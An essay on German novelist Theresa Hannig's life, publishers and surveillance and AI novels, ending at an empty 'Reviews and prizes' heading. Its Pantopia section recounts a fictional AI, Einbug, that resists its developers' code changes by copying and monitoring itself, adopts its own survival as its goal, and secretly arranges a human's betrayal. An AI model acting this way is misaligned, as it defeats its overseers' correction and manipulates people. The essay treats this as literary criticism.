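# Theresa Hannig: from political science and software work to German science fiction

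## Studies, software work and the German science fiction market

Theresa Hannig (born in Munich in 1984) is a German science fiction novelist. Her best-known books are *Die Optimierer* ("The Optimisers", 2017), about a state that watches its citizens to find each of them the right place, and *Pantopia* (2022), in which an artificial intelligence founds a world republic. She also writes short stories and a column for the Berlin daily *taz*. The innovation researcher Breuer (2024), in *Science Fiction*, calls her work "socially critical science fiction", which is about right, since both novels design a political order and hand much of it to machines. Hannig studied political science and worked in software, solar energy and lighting before she wrote for a living, so she brought training in politics and some practical knowledge of software to the novels.

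### Political science, with two minors

Short biographies of Hannig differ on what she studied. Three mention only political science: the author note to FISCHER Tor's *Parts Per Million* (2024), her fifth novel; *Theresa Hannig*, an English-language profile by the literary agency uklitag; and *Komm nach Pantopia. Hier sind alle willkommen!*, Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's announcement of a public reading. *Die Optimierer*, the online shop page where the German digital-rights association Digitalcourage sells her debut novel, lists political science, philosophy and economics, all at LMU Munich.

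Hannig said in a 2017 interview for the volunteer-run magazine *Phantast*, in an issue on power by Madera, Niemann and Böker, that her main subject was political science and her minors were philosophy and economics. She studied for a Magister, the degree that German universities gave in the humanities and social sciences before they switched to bachelor's and master's degrees. Magister students could add two minor subjects. Both versions of her studies are therefore correct, and the shorter one leaves out the minors.

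Hannig studied philosophy alongside political science because it had always interested her and because political theory cannot do without it. She chose economics because it gives a fairly good overview of how the economy works and why. By 2017 her degree was too long ago for her to feel at home in any of the three subjects, but what she had learned had become "a kind of background noise" in her life. It had taught her to think critically and to question things.

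The same interview gives some idea of this background. 2017 was a federal election year, and Hannig was asked how much power the people really have in Germany. She starts with the Basic Law, the German constitution, under which all state authority comes from the people. That is the theory, she says, before turning to misleading media and politicians, and to turnout. Brexit and Donald Trump's presidency both came about through formally democratic procedures, but because so many people stayed at home, she doubts that either result expressed the will of the majority. She thinks non-voters give radical movements more room than the movements' numbers warrant, and would rather people spoiled their ballots than stayed at home. These opinions don't require a degree, but politics students learn early to compare formal rules with what happens in practice, and Hannig based the government in *Die Optimierer*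 on the gap between the two.

### Software, SAP, solar power and light

Digitalcourage also has the fullest list of Hannig's jobs: software developer, SAP consultant, project manager for solar installations and lighting designer. FISCHER Tor and uklitag list software developer, project manager and lighting designer, leaving out the SAP work and the mention of solar installations. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar lists only software developer and lighting designer.

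SAP is a company in south-west Germany, and people also use the name for its main product, the software that large organisations use to run their accounts, purchasing, stock and payroll. An SAP consultant finds out how such an organisation works and sets up the software to match, though often the organisation ends up changing how it works to suit the software. That experience could be useful to a novelist interested in administration, but Hannig does not connect it to her fiction in the 2017 interview.

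Little is documented about these years beyond the job titles. The author notes name no employers and give no years, and they may not list the jobs in chronological order. A lighting designer may plan the lights for office buildings or for a stage, and there is no record of which Hannig did, or of how large the solar projects were. The dates can only be estimated roughly. Hannig was 32 when the manuscript of *Die Optimierer* won a prize in the autumn of 2016. A Magister normally took about four and a half years, so if she started university soon after school and finished on time, she had seven or eight years for all four occupations before the prize. Some of them may have continued after it, since she was still talking about colleagues at work in 2017, and FISCHER Tor gives no date for her change to full-time writing.

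"Software developer" can mean many kinds of work, and none of Hannig's four job titles points to expertise in machine learning or AI more broadly. It seems safest for readers of her AI novels to credit her with knowing how programs are written and how they affect the people who have to use them, which is useful knowledge for a novelist.

### A hobby that few people knew about

Hannig says she started writing when she was about eight. She was bored and went into her mother's study to complain. Her mother, a busy German teacher, told her to write a story, and she did. Hannig told Madera and colleagues that those early stories now embarrass her so much that she can hardly read them. Writing remained a hobby for about the next twenty-five years, and she told so few people about it that she calls it her "dark secret".

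Hannig also collects things that colleagues, friends and relatives say, and once a year she prints the best of them in a small book of her own so that funny moments do not get lost. She occasionally uses one of these situations in a story, which is the most concrete link between office and fiction in her own account. Digitalcourage goes further and credits experience from both her degree and her working life with inspiring *Die Optimierer*, but such claims are common in author notes, and this one has no detail about which experience inspired what.

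Hannig got into print by winning a competition. She was searching websites and forums for ways to place a manuscript when she found the Stefan-Lübbe-Preis, a new prize for an unpublished novel, in a list of contests. She says winning it fulfilled an absolute dream. A professional jury had given her the confirmation she had wanted for years, and she could finally say that she was a writer.

Hannig used to read a lot of science fiction and fantasy, but her reading had moved away from science fiction by the time she was about to enter the genre. In 2017 she preferred stories that look ordinary at first but have something strange going on in them, and named the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami, who never explains the magical moments in his stories. She also admired Michael Cunningham's *The Hours*, in which she says hardly anything happens.

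### Phantastik and two of its publishers

German publishers and readers use the word *Phantastik* for science fiction, fantasy and horror together. The nearest English equivalent is "speculative fiction". *Phantastik* is wider than *Fantasy*, which German borrowed from English as the name for the fantasy genre alone. Tor Online uses the wider word in the title of *Sapphische Phantastik* (2026), an article about love between women in these genres, and the catalogue on the same website includes space opera, hard science fiction, near-future stories, high fantasy, urban fantasy and "romantasy". The *Phantast* issue with Hannig's interview is similarly broad. It reviews Malka Older's *Infomocracy*, a thriller about a world election in which every group of 100,000 people picks its own government, as well as a comic fantasy by Terry Pratchett.

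Madera asked why democracy fares so poorly in genre fiction, with kings ruling in fantasy and dictators in science fiction. Hannig answered that most genre novels are not meant to be political thrillers and use the political system as a backdrop. A clear chain of command, with clear good and evil, is easier to handle, she said. She added that her own book does have a democracy, but that a democracy does not guarantee freedom or justice.

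Her AI novels came out with two different publishers. Bastei Lübbe, in Cologne, is a large publisher of popular fiction, and science fiction is only one part of its list. It built its business on the pulp booklets sold by German newsagents, such as the crime series *Jerry Cotton*, and it publishes Ken Follett and Dan Brown in German. Fischer Tor is a specialist science fiction and fantasy imprint, launched in 2016 by S. Fischer, an old literary publisher in Frankfurt, as a German counterpart to the American publisher Tor Books. The Holtzbrinck group owns both Fischer Tor and Tor Books. Fischer Tor also runs Tor Online, a combined shop and magazine about the genre.

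Lübbe published Hannig's first two novels, at a time when some specialist lists were not obviously open to a woman writing science fiction in German. The Frankfurt Book Fair's first science fiction panel was titled "Think Ursula!" in honour of the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. Before it began, critics pointed out that the three publishers supporting it, Heyne, Tor and Piper, had no female science fiction author on their lists. Hannig and Judith C. Vogt were publishing their science fiction with Lübbe, and Annette Juretzki was with a small press. Hannig moved to Fischer Tor with *Pantopia*.

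### Who decides the prizes

The Phantastische Akademie, an association that promotes Phantastik in German, gives the Seraph, a prize with separate awards for the best book and the best debut. Publishers submit titles, and a jury narrows them to a longlist and then a shortlist before choosing the winners. The academy usually announces the winners at the Leipzig Book Fair in spring. Because the prize covers all Phantastik, science fiction novels compete with fantasy novels.

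The Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, which has existed since 1981, is only for science fiction. It is named after Kurd Laßwitz, who wrote *Auf zwei Planeten* (1897), an early German novel about Martians. In most categories, writers, translators, editors, publishers, illustrators and journalists who work in German-language science fiction vote on the work of their colleagues, some of them competitors. The prize was modelled on the American Nebula Award, which writers give to one another.

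The Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD), a fan association, has awarded the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis every year since 1985 to the best novel and the best short story in German. A committee reads the year's output and votes, and the club openly invites keen readers to take part. The 2022 timetable set nominations for April and the selection of winners for June, with a ceremony tentatively planned for August at a fan convention in Schwerin.

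### Strong AI, utopia and dystopia

Schweitzer Online's *Pantopia*, a bookseller's page, describes the machine in that novel as the first "strong artificial intelligence" on the planet. The philosopher John Searle introduced the expression in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In *Pantopia* it means a machine that has general intelligence and is aware of itself. Its two developers had set out to write only a share-trading program, a tool for one task. A system's ability to handle a very wide range of tasks does not settle whether it is aware of anything.

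*Dystopische Strukturen in der Literatur des beginnenden 21. Jahrhunderts* (Mazurek, 2020), a Vienna thesis that examines *Die Optimierer* alongside Juli Zeh's *Corpus Delicti*, traces the word "utopia" to Thomas More's book of 1516. More formed it from the Greek for "not" and "place", and in English it sounds the same as "eutopia", a good place. A literary utopia describes a society that has corrected a fault the author sees in the real world. Early writers set these societies on remote islands or in closed valleys. With the industrial revolution, writers began to set them in the future, where machines provided much of people's happiness.

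In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and worship, almost as a god, a machine that regulates everything. When it breaks down, so does their society. Mazurek also sets out a more general argument from political critics of utopia, that a perfect order has no room for change or dissent, so its rulers can keep it perfect only by force. The dystopia grew out of these doubts about utopia. The word dates from the eighteenth century but became established as the name of a genre only towards the end of the twentieth.

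A utopia is an imagined society better than the reader's own and a dystopia is a worse one, so the label depends on who is judging. The state promises its citizens happiness both in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and in Hannig's *Die Optimierer*. Hannig thinks that utopia and dystopia often differ only in how the same world is interpreted, and she expected many people to take the society in her first novel for a utopia. In *Utopian Promise or Dystopian Nightmare*, Burdziej comes to a similar view of *Pantopia*, finding dystopian features in a book presented as a utopia and calling the boundary between the two fluid.

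Hannig's own test for a utopia is freedom. For her, a surveillance state can never be a utopia, however well it does everything else. She told Madera and colleagues that of course she has something to hide, and that she would like to be able to scratch her backside without worrying that someone is recording it for later use.

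## Die Optimierer: the prize manuscript and its surveillance state

Bastei Lübbe awarded the first Stefan-Lübbe-Preis in October 2016 to Hannig's manuscript of *Die Optimierer*. According to the book-tracking website Margins, the prize brought her a contract for the novel. The book, a paperback of about 300 pages in 52 short chapters, came out on 29 September 2017. A theatre in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, launched it the next day with a staged reading. In March 2018 it won the Seraph for best debut. A theatre in Dresden put on a stage version in June 2019, the month the sequel appeared.

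In *Unterrichtsmaterialien*, a teaching pack on Hannig's own website, Jung-Gohlke (2021) recommends the novel for German, ethics and social studies from year ten and reports that senior classes had already read it several times, mostly with enthusiasm.

### Plato in 2052

In a long interview in Schmeink (2020), *Der optimierte Mensch*, Hannig says she wanted to apply the just state of Plato's *Republic* to the present day, but moved it to 2052 to get round "some technical problems". In Plato's city, justice means that everyone does the work that suits their nature, while philosophers rule because they know what is good. The novel's official greeting, "Jeder an seinem Platz" ("everyone in their place"), more or less sums up this definition. Labour was presumably one of the technical problems, since Plato's thinkers need farmers to feed them, whereas Hannig's citizens have robots. The name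 of the agency chief, Trasymachos, is a more troubling borrowing from the *Republic*, in which Thrasymachus argues that justice is whatever benefits the stronger.

The novel is set in the Bundesrepublik Europa (Federal Republic of Europe), which includes Germany. High fences and advanced technology keep refugees out, and the economy does without imports. Eating a goose is a serious crime. Hannig explains the ban in a background document on her website, but not in the novel. Farmland could no longer supply both bioenergy and meat, so in 2029 the authorities outlawed meat from animals that had eaten crops fit for people. The republic still holds elections, and its parties include the Greens, the conservatives and a League for Robot Rights.

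Its economic and social order is the *Optimalwohlökonomie*, the "optimal welfare economy", in which the state pursues the greatest possible good of all instead of the greatest profit by finding each citizen's best place. Its legal core is a third paragraph that Hannig invents for Article 2 of the Basic Law, which gives every citizen the right, the claim and the duty to a place that matches their abilities and inclinations. The duty is the dangerous part, because people can decline to use a right. The real Article 2 has only two paragraphs and opens with the right to free development of the personality.

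The state can ignore profit only because robots do most of the simple and repetitive work. The newest models, called Basileus (plural Basilei), look so human that the main character, Samson Freitag, fails to recognise them as robots in the street.

Every citizen also receives a basic income, whether they work or not. People for whom the state finds no suitable job go into *Kontemplation* ("contemplation"), where they have the income and as much free time as they like. Hannig told Schmeink that she sees no way around a basic income in the real world once robots do much of the work. In the novel, though, the payment depends on surveillance, because the state calculates the amount by analysing what people buy.

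The surveillance runs through a contact lens that replaces the phone, the computer and the television and draws its power from body heat and the salt in tears. Its software runs on remote servers, which also store everything the wearer sees and hears. People call the software *Blockwart*, after the lowest-ranking Nazi party officials, who each monitored a block of houses. It recognises faces, steers shared cars and collects health data.

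The Agentur für Lebensberatung ("agency for life advice") uses the data to choose careers for citizens. Before the interview, citizens sign a contract promising to accept the result. The first consultation is free, and most people probably do get a job they like. But the job market largely follows the agency's findings, so anyone who would rather choose a different career has poor chances, and changing jobs later is nearly impossible.

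The state controls its citizens through a points score. They earn points for clearing snow, reading aloud to the elderly and filing *Korrekturvermerke* ("correction notes") about faults in the system. They lose points for starting an engine too loudly or splitting up with a partner. Below 500 points, they cannot work for a state agency. Below 400, they become "piret", a word Hannig made up for people who may not vote, drink alcohol or have children and must be home by 8 p.m. Other people can see this status through their lenses. Below 300, the state sends them to the *Internat* ("boarding school") for re-education.

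### How Samson Freitag loses 817 points

Samson is a life adviser and believes in all of it. When the story begins, he is 20 points short of the 1,000 he needs for a promotion. In the first chapter he advises a young woman, Martina Fischer. He can find no particular skills or interests in her, and he sends her into *Kontemplation*, telling her that neither the state nor the economy needs her. She kills herself, and the state accuses Samson of negligent killing by omission in office.

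By then Samson has found a mistake of his own. Seven years earlier he could not decide whether a client named Ercan Böser should become a politician or an actor, and Böser's eloquence persuaded him to choose politics. Böser now leads the rising Optimiser Party. Watching the recording again, Samson notices that Böser was acting, speaking only in quotations from Georg Büchner's play *Dantons Tod*. Samson files a correction note, as a good citizen should, but the agency's psychiatrist later tells him that it never arrived.

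Jung-Gohlke reconstructs the score from the text:

| What happens | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the story | | 980 |
| Separation from his girlfriend | −40 | 940 |
| His parents' conviction for eating meat | −240 | 700 |
| Two parking offences and a forbidden visit to his parents | −20 | 680 |
| Provisional penalty for Martina's death | −300 | 380 |
| Kicking his car, not taking his tablets, lying and denying the lie | −17 | 363 |
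| End of the provisional penalty | +300 | 663 |
| Final penalty for Martina's death | −500 | 163 |

The final penalty for Martina's death would by itself have left Samson with 480 points, and he would have lost his job but kept his vote. He ends up in the *Internat* because he had also lost 240 points for his parents' roast goose, which had so appalled him that he walked out of the house.

The rules also make each further offence more likely. Samson is locked out of his car because of alleged paranoid schizophrenia, so he kicks it, and a security robot cautions him. His eye can no longer tolerate the lens, and without it he can't call a lift or open his front door. Then the police summon him over a "statistical warning" that his life has come to resemble those of people who went on to commit crimes against the state. They compare this to a weather forecast, but a forecast doesn't affect the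 weather, and the treatment Samson gets would turn plenty of people against the state. Soon afterwards, an underground group invites him to help assassinate Böser. He refuses, still hoping that the system's procedures will clear him.

The state sends Samson a household robot with Martina's face and memories. When he asks whether he is to blame for her death, it says no, but adds that he knew from the start what the result would be and should have stopped her from signing the contract. In the last chapters Samson discovers that he has become a robot himself and that Böser is the robots' puppet, and he comes to see their rule as a blessing for humanity. Hannig says in the interview that the robots' motive is to have Samson help them improve the system, since he has got to know its every weak spot.

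### Machines, data or officials

Hannig herself objects to the data collection. She told Schmeink that she rejects surveillance in any form and had installed WhatsApp only under protest, because her family was missing out socially without it. She does not object to technology in general. She had worked for two years at a company that made solar modules and built solar parks, then designed lighting for a supplier of induction lamps, and at the time of the interview she had a 3D printer and a virtual-reality headset at home. The author note in her second novel also lists work as an IT security consultant, the job closest to the subject of her first novel.

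Schmeink reads the novel similarly, drawing on Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism. Zuboff describes companies that collect more data about behaviour than they need and sell predictions made from the surplus. In *Die Optimierer* a state does the same and uses the predictions to control people.

The data alone don't explain what happened to Martina, though. If the agency had held the same recordings but she had been free to refuse its verdict, she could have gone home angry and looked for work. But she could not get out of the contract. Samson is a good example of an official who trusts the system, since he took her through the procedure like any other client. But the novel is hard to read as a complaint about officials alone, because Dr Fleischmann, the agency psychiatrist who reproaches Samson for a lack of humanity, turns out to be a robot.

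New Books in German's *The Optimisers* (2018), a review for foreign publishers, describes the danger as a world that puts technological solutions above human autonomy. "Autonomy" seems the right word, because the adviser and the robot rulers are both sure they know what is best for other people, and neither has to accept a refusal. Surveillance matters so much because it lets them believe they can decide without asking.

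### Die Unvollkommenen

In the first novel, the *Internat* is only a threat, and no scene shows what happens there. In *Die Unvollkommenen* ("The Imperfect"; Hannig, 2019), the new heroine, Lila Richter, wakes up on the way to it. She led the underground group that tried to recruit Samson, and a court convicted her of high treason on 10 October 2052. She was still free during that year's Oktoberfest, which normally ends in early October, so her arrest, trial and life sentence could have taken a few weeks at most.

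She has spent the five years since then unconscious in the *Verwahrung* ("storage"), which has replaced almost all prisons. Convicts lie in a hall with tubes in their mouths and noses, on beds that bend and stretch their limbs. A robot social worker praises the system's low cost and unprecedented record on reoffending. The *Internat* turns out to be a white villa on the Baltic coast with jacuzzis and a magnificent breakfast buffet. Lila gets room 451, surely a reference to Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*. She finds a suicide pill on her pillow and mistakes it for a welcome sweet. She is only required to plan no more crimes, and if she behaves she may stay for the rest of her life.

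Outside, Samson is now an artificial intelligence whom people worship as a kind of god-king. Lila escapes, but he tracks her down and offers her a deal. She also has to undergo "integration", which replaces the lens with implants for sight, hearing and emotion. Through them Samson can watch people and set off rapture or unbearable pain, and he has built a religion on this power. Lila realises that people love him because he tampers with their brains. He offers believers the *Reines Land* ("Pure Land"), a simulated world into which they can upload their minds.

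The novel's main addition on AI is the question of whether machines can suffer. Each Basileus has the personality and memories of a real person who has died. Hannig reasons that rulers must be partly human to know what is good for humans. By 2057 these robots have almost disappeared. Some could not cope with their new existence and destroyed themselves, and Samson killed most of the others because their thinking did not fit the optimal goals. Eoin Kophler, one of their developers, says it was a grave mistake to make a creature that can suffer.

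Their successors, the Custos robots, have no human memories. They are named after Plato's guardians, who own nothing and fight for the city. They work without pay, call themselves "digital humans" and wear a red eleven as a sign of pride. But they can feel too, and they notice that people treat them as second-class. One of them recites Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* with the questions turned into statements: if you prick us, we do not bleed; if you insult us, we are not supposed to take revenge. Hannig points out that this last line does not mean the robots are unaffected by insults.

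On this point Hannig agrees with her character Kophler. She told Schmeink that people should avoid building machines that can feel, because the earth already has plenty of sensitive non-human beings, the animals, "and we are terrible to them". In the novel, Samson describes faith as a service contract in which God rewards people for prayer and obedience, and Hannig says she meant those words seriously.

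The sequel undoes the ending of the first book, in which Samson comes to accept a government of wise machines. Five years later, one of these machines has killed most of the others, and people who have lost their jobs to robots attack robots in the streets. Lila is left in power at the end. One faction wants no AI at all, another wants humans to merge with it, and a third demands equal rights for robots. She sides with none of them and erases all data, memories and relationships, so that everyone has to start again. This drastic answer leaves open how people and machines should live together afterwards.

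### Reviews and a correction

New Books in German, which promotes German books to foreign publishers, called *Die Optimierer* "fresh and exciting" and found its world alarmingly close. Schmeink praises both novels for presenting a range of positions on AI without settling on one, and returned to the subject in English in *Optimizing the Human* (2022). Mazurek chose the first novel partly because scholars had paid so little attention to German-language dystopias.

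Jung-Gohlke is friendly to the book but calls every character except Samson flat, there mainly to reflect his behaviour. That seems fair, at least for Martina, who has more to say as a robot than she did when alive. The teaching pack also presents an argument against the novel's politics. It suggests, with China in mind, that total surveillance might improve life for many people in a very unequal and corrupt society, because everyone would then be equally unfree.

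Reviewers had always taken the *Reines Land* (Pure Land) for a Christian heaven, but Hannig explained to Schmeink that it comes from Amitabha Buddhism. An enlightened person who could enter nirvana instead creates the Pure Land, where others can prepare for the last step. Hannig liked the idea of a waiting room for salvation but would not upload her own mind to one, saying that even heaven should have an emergency exit.

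## Pantopia: an AI founds a world republic

The small press Edition Roter Drache published Hannig's third novel, the mystery thriller *König und Meister*, in February 2021. According to the publisher's summary of the audiobook on Audible, Ada König wants to find out what her father was about to tell her when he wrenched the steering wheel round. A year later Fischer Tor published *Pantopia*, in which Hannig returned to the subject of the state, this time to imagine its abolition.

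Hannig has explained her turn to utopia more fully than her change of publisher. The closest she comes to giving a reason for changing publisher is in the novel's acknowledgements, where she thanks Andy Hahnemann, an editor at Fischer Tor, for understanding at once what she was after and for putting her back on the right path when she had almost forgotten it. She explains the utopia by writing that she always wanted a better world, and that if she couldn't manage it in reality, she would at least do it on paper. The dedication includes everyone who demonstrates for the climate on Fridays. She has also taught a workshop on utopia. In its announcement, *Beyond dystopia*, Theater an der Ruhr complains that disaster, fear and powerlessness often dominate people's pictures of the future.

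An older reason goes back to her degree. Hannig thanks the political scientist Christopher Daase for not abandoning her in her last seminar, when she had dismissed the "realistic utopia". The phrase comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the best political order that people could achieve as they are. Hannig lists his book *The Law of Peoples* among her sources for the novel. Rawls did not want a world state, though, because he agreed with Immanuel Kant that a single world government would end in despotism. In *Pantopia*, Hannig returns to the idea she once dismissed and takes it much further than Rawls did, to a world republic.

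### From trading program to Einbug

Patricia Jung and Henry Shevek are ambitious graduates in Munich around the early 2030s. (Henry's surname is also the name of the physicist in Ursula K. Le Guin's anarchist utopia *The Dispossessed*, another book on Hannig's list.) DIGIT, an IT company with a green image, has invited five teams to spend two years competing to build a program that trades shares. Patricia and Henry's program, KINVI, predicts prices by analysing texts on the internet, mostly social media posts. It makes moderate profits, but after thirteen months it still crashes, and they can't find the fault. It keeps reading Google Books instead of sticking to the market.

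Readers know more than the programmers, because KINVI has short chapters of its own. *Unterrichtsmaterialien Pantopia* (Jung-Gohlke, 2022) traces its development through them. KINVI's main goal, "Ziel_0", is to maximise profit. It works out that human beings, the subject of most books, have the greatest influence on profit, so it sets itself the further goal of finding out what a human being is. Then it notices that somebody is changing its code. The changes get in the way of its goal, so it makes backup copies, monitors the two people responsible and finally emails them to make them stop. It comes to call itself Einbug, from "ein Bug", German for "a bug".

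The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, resist changes to the goal and acquire resources. Einbug does all of this, although nobody has programmed a will to live into it. Hannig attributes its consciousness, however, to chance, and Patricia tells Einbug that it came about as accidentally as humanity did. The conception draws heavily on "Ghost in the Machine", a talk by the AI researcher Joscha Bach. The novel appeared about nine months before ChatGPT, when a program that learns language by reading enormous numbers of texts probably seemed more fanciful to most readers than it does now.

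Patricia and Henry fear what DIGIT would do with Einbug, so they set out to lose their jobs. They tell Einbug to invest in arms manufacturers and companies that profit from disasters, divert some of the gains to their own accounts, and tip off the press about where DIGIT's money comes from. DIGIT sacks them, and they fly with the code on USB sticks to the fictional Greek island of Edafos, where Henry has bought a hotel resort and built a data centre. The stolen gains from arms shares fund the start of Pantopia, a pacifist republic. By the time Patricia admits to the investments on television, Pantopia has bought DIGIT and the arms companies.

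On Edafos, Einbug reads everything it can find online, refuses to communicate for two weeks and returns with a new main goal, to continue existing. It concludes that it can only be safe if the future goes well for all thinking beings, partly because it needs electricity, processors and people to repair them. By the end, 39 engineers look after its hardware in Antarctica. Henry is enthusiastic about the plan for a world republic. Patricia thinks Einbug is a mad dictator and wants to switch it off. She agrees to the plan only after a private conversation with Einbug, and is still frightened.

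### Twelve principles and a forty-euro T-shirt

The republic's members call themselves Archen, from the Greek for "rule", because they rule themselves and are subject to nobody. German readers will also think of *die Arche*, Noah's ark. Anyone can become an Arche by declaring that they want to and entering into a contract.

Jung-Gohlke reprints the republic's twelve principles. The first makes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the basis of all law. The republic is open to every rational being, so Einbug can join. Members may not take part in wars or make or sell weapons, and the republic must preserve nature. All members must join its financial system, since its courts and welfare work through money, and everyone receives a monthly basic income through the payment system Pantopay. Members pay taxes on goods and services according to the harm these do to the environment or society.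 They may propose new laws at any time and have a duty to vote on the laws that affect them, which would solve the problem of non-voters that Hannig complained about in 2017. All administrative records, draft laws and contracts are open to every member.

Pantopia changes the economy mainly through taxes. In the prologue, Einbug explains them with a T-shirt. A discount shop used to be able to sell one for 5 euros at a profit, because the price left out the environmental damage from growing the cotton, and because neither the seamstresses in Bangladesh nor the sales staff earned enough for a decent life. Einbug's programs now calculate the missing costs and add them as a tax, which brings the shirt to its "world price" of at least 40 euros. The shop gets 5, and the other 35 go to Pantopia, which spends them on repairing the damage and improving conditions for the pickers and seamstresses. Since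 the badly made shirt is no longer cheaper than a well-made one, manufacturers change their methods. The most destructive products become too expensive for anyone to buy, while beneficial ones get a subsidy.

Einbug calls this "perfect capitalism with complete transparency". Economists would recognise it as a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, who suggested about a century ago that producers should pay for the damage they cause to others. The difficulty has always been setting the right amount, which the novel makes look a little too easy. Software may well be able to calculate how much water went into a shirt, but putting a value in euros on a lost species is a different kind of problem, and the ninth principle, on taxes, doesn't specify who decides.

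Still, Pantopia's economy is much freer than the *Optimalwohlökonomie* of *Die Optimierer*, where the state finds each citizen's place. People in Pantopia choose their own work, and only prices influence them. The basic income covers food, clothing, housing, health, education and culture, but Einbug expects people to keep working because most want to be better off than their neighbours. The influence of prices is deliberate, however. In Jung-Gohlke's summary, Einbug plans to "reprogram" people with the help of money.

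Einbug sees no need for states once everyone can vote by phone or computer. It also thinks a world government would be impossible, because living conditions differ too much from place to place. Voters settle regional problems regionally and decide together only on what concerns everybody. Armies disappear along with the states, which ends war.

### Einbug's argument

Einbug's case for founding the republic itself, without waiting for people to do it, goes roughly like this:

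1. Reason binds every rational being, and Einbug is a rational being.
2. People act badly because they lack information and resources.
3. An AI can supply both.

Einbug therefore ought to step in. In the most detailed criticism, *Utopische Verheissung oder dystopischer Alptraum*, Burdziej (2025) reads the novel as a plea for technological solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any human problem.

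Einbug has read Kant correctly on the first premise. Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that moral laws hold for rational beings as such, and humans are only one kind. Einbug concludes that it has both duties and rights, and in the last chapter it demands the protection of human rights for itself. Burdziej asks whether a machine that behaves morally only because people programmed it that way is a moral agent. That objection is rather weak against Einbug, because its programmers told it to maximise profit and it gave itself a different goal.

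Einbug's motive is the bigger problem. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant gives him no moral credit. Einbug helps humanity because it wants to go on existing, which looks very much like the shopkeeper's reason. Only the epilogue suggests a better motive, when, a hundred years later, people no longer need Einbug and it accepts that its consciousness is fading.

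Einbug also clearly breaks a rule from the book it relies on, Kant's ban on treating a person merely as a means. Late in the novel, the police arrest Patricia in Munich because Mikkel Seemann, her former boss at DIGIT and the man she loves, has given her away. She later learns that Einbug planned the betrayal without telling her, because it had calculated that people would rise up worldwide only for a heroine who had become a victim.

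Jung-Gohlke reports that Hannig, on Austrian radio, attributed Einbug's benevolence to the positive training it had received from its programmers, an explanation that has little to do with Kant. Much of the training in the novel is conversation. Patricia and Henry decide to be honest with Einbug, and in long chats they explain how people differ from programs and why different countries punish different things. Burdziej reasonably worries that Einbug, which calls itself non-human but learned everything from human texts, may have picked up human prejudices along with the ethics.

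According to the second premise, a person is a kind of program that makes the best of whatever resources and information it has. Einbug says people behave "suboptimally" because they have never had enough of either. The premise is close to the view of the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, whom Hannig credits with encouraging her to look for the good in people. Burdziej notices that Einbug does not apply the premise consistently. In a speech on Edafos, the new members hear that nobody is born a criminal, and that neglect, injustice and lack of education turn good people into bad ones. Yet Einbug says of the last people who resist Pantopia that terror lies in their nature and that they will die out.

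These last opponents are all warlords or religious extremists, and Burdziej objects that the novel allows for no other reason to reject the republic. This is true of the ending, but less so of the book as a whole. Angelika Beerbaum, a police specialist in cybercrime, has a strong sense of justice and considers Pantopia a great danger, and Hannig tells several chapters from her point of view. Patricia, too, calls Einbug a dictator at first. But she later changes her mind, and at the end Einbug tells Beerbaum not to be afraid and to come to Pantopia, which addresses her fear but not her objections. It is also not obvious that information and money make people good, since the managers of the arms companies had plenty of both.

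The remaining claim is that an AI can supply what people lack. The writer Evgeny Morozov, who made "solutionism" a term of criticism, argues that solutionism reduces political and moral problems to technical ones, treats symptoms instead of causes, and sometimes creates the problem in the first place. Burdziej's example is fitness trackers, which turn not counting steps into a failure of self-control, even though many people stayed healthy without counting. In the prologue, Einbug says that founding Pantopia required a non-human intelligence. Burdziej finds this deeply dystopian because it implies that people can't organise their own lives justly. In *Harmonious Coexistence Thanks to AI*, Bescansa similarly asks whether the novel gives up the hope that people might voluntarily restrain themselves for the common good.

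Morozov's criticism only partly fits the novel, because a basic income, a tax on harm and the end of the nation state are political measures that address causes. Einbug calls them old ideas that people only had to take seriously. It contributes the calculation and the means for everyone to vote. It describes its job as steering complicated processes and making recommendations, and says that nobody, "not even I", may rise above the other members.

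Burdziej calls Einbug a benevolent dictator, and the best answer to her is probably that members have the right to make their own laws. But under the tenth principle, software checks before publication whether a proposed law is plausible, workable and consistent with existing laws. A proposal to change existing laws is bound to have trouble with the last test, and the principle leaves open what happens when a proposal fails. If the software can block it, whoever controls the software can keep the constitution as it is. Burdziej compares the members' votes with Rousseau's idea that citizens stay free by obeying laws they have given themselves, and Einbug with Hobbes's strong ruler, to whom people surrender freedom in return for peace. She warns that Einbug could end up dictating the common will.

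### Who can stay outside

Pantopia promises to be completely non-violent and to let all people decide for themselves which system they live in. Its members largely keep the first promise during the founding. When Greek forces move in on Edafos, Einbug asks everyone not to resist and destroys its own hardware. It is to be rebuilt in Antarctica from servers already on their way there by ship. Patricia calls on the members to stay peaceful. After her arrest, thousands camp on the Königsplatz in Munich and go on strike. By then Pantopia has at least 420 million members, about one person in twenty. Einbug had earlier mentioned 3.5 per cent of the population, presumably a reference to the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that hardly any non-violent campaign had failed after mobilising that share of a country's people.

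Rulers who fight back still kill tens of thousands of people. Einbug regrets this. But Seemann has just told Patricia that Einbug calculated every development in advance, including her rescue. If that is true, Einbug must have expected many of these deaths.

The second promise is harder to keep. Burdziej asks whether people join freely if they have no alternative, and the answer seems to depend on when they join. Guido, who runs a burger stall and wants to be part of something big, signs up early. He can go home to Germany afterwards and carry on selling burgers, so his choice is free enough, even with a basic income to tempt him. Once the states have dissolved, people who don't want to join have nowhere else to go. The twelve principles explain how to join but not how to leave, so Pantopia seems to lack the emergency exit that Hannig wants even in heaven. The Universal Declaration of Human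 Rights might help, since it protects people from compulsory membership of an association and gives them the right to change their nationality, but there is no other nationality to change to when only one republic exists.

Pantopia also has a surveillance problem, although Hannig rules out surveillance in any utopia. Einbug has access to every digital system. When Beerbaum talks to it at a Pantopia centre in Munich, it recognises that she works for an investigating authority. If contracts really are open to all members without restriction, neighbours can presumably read each other's tenancy agreements. The archive in Antarctica must be at least as large as the state's in *Die Optimierer*, and the main safeguard is Einbug's good intentions.

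### Reviews and prizes

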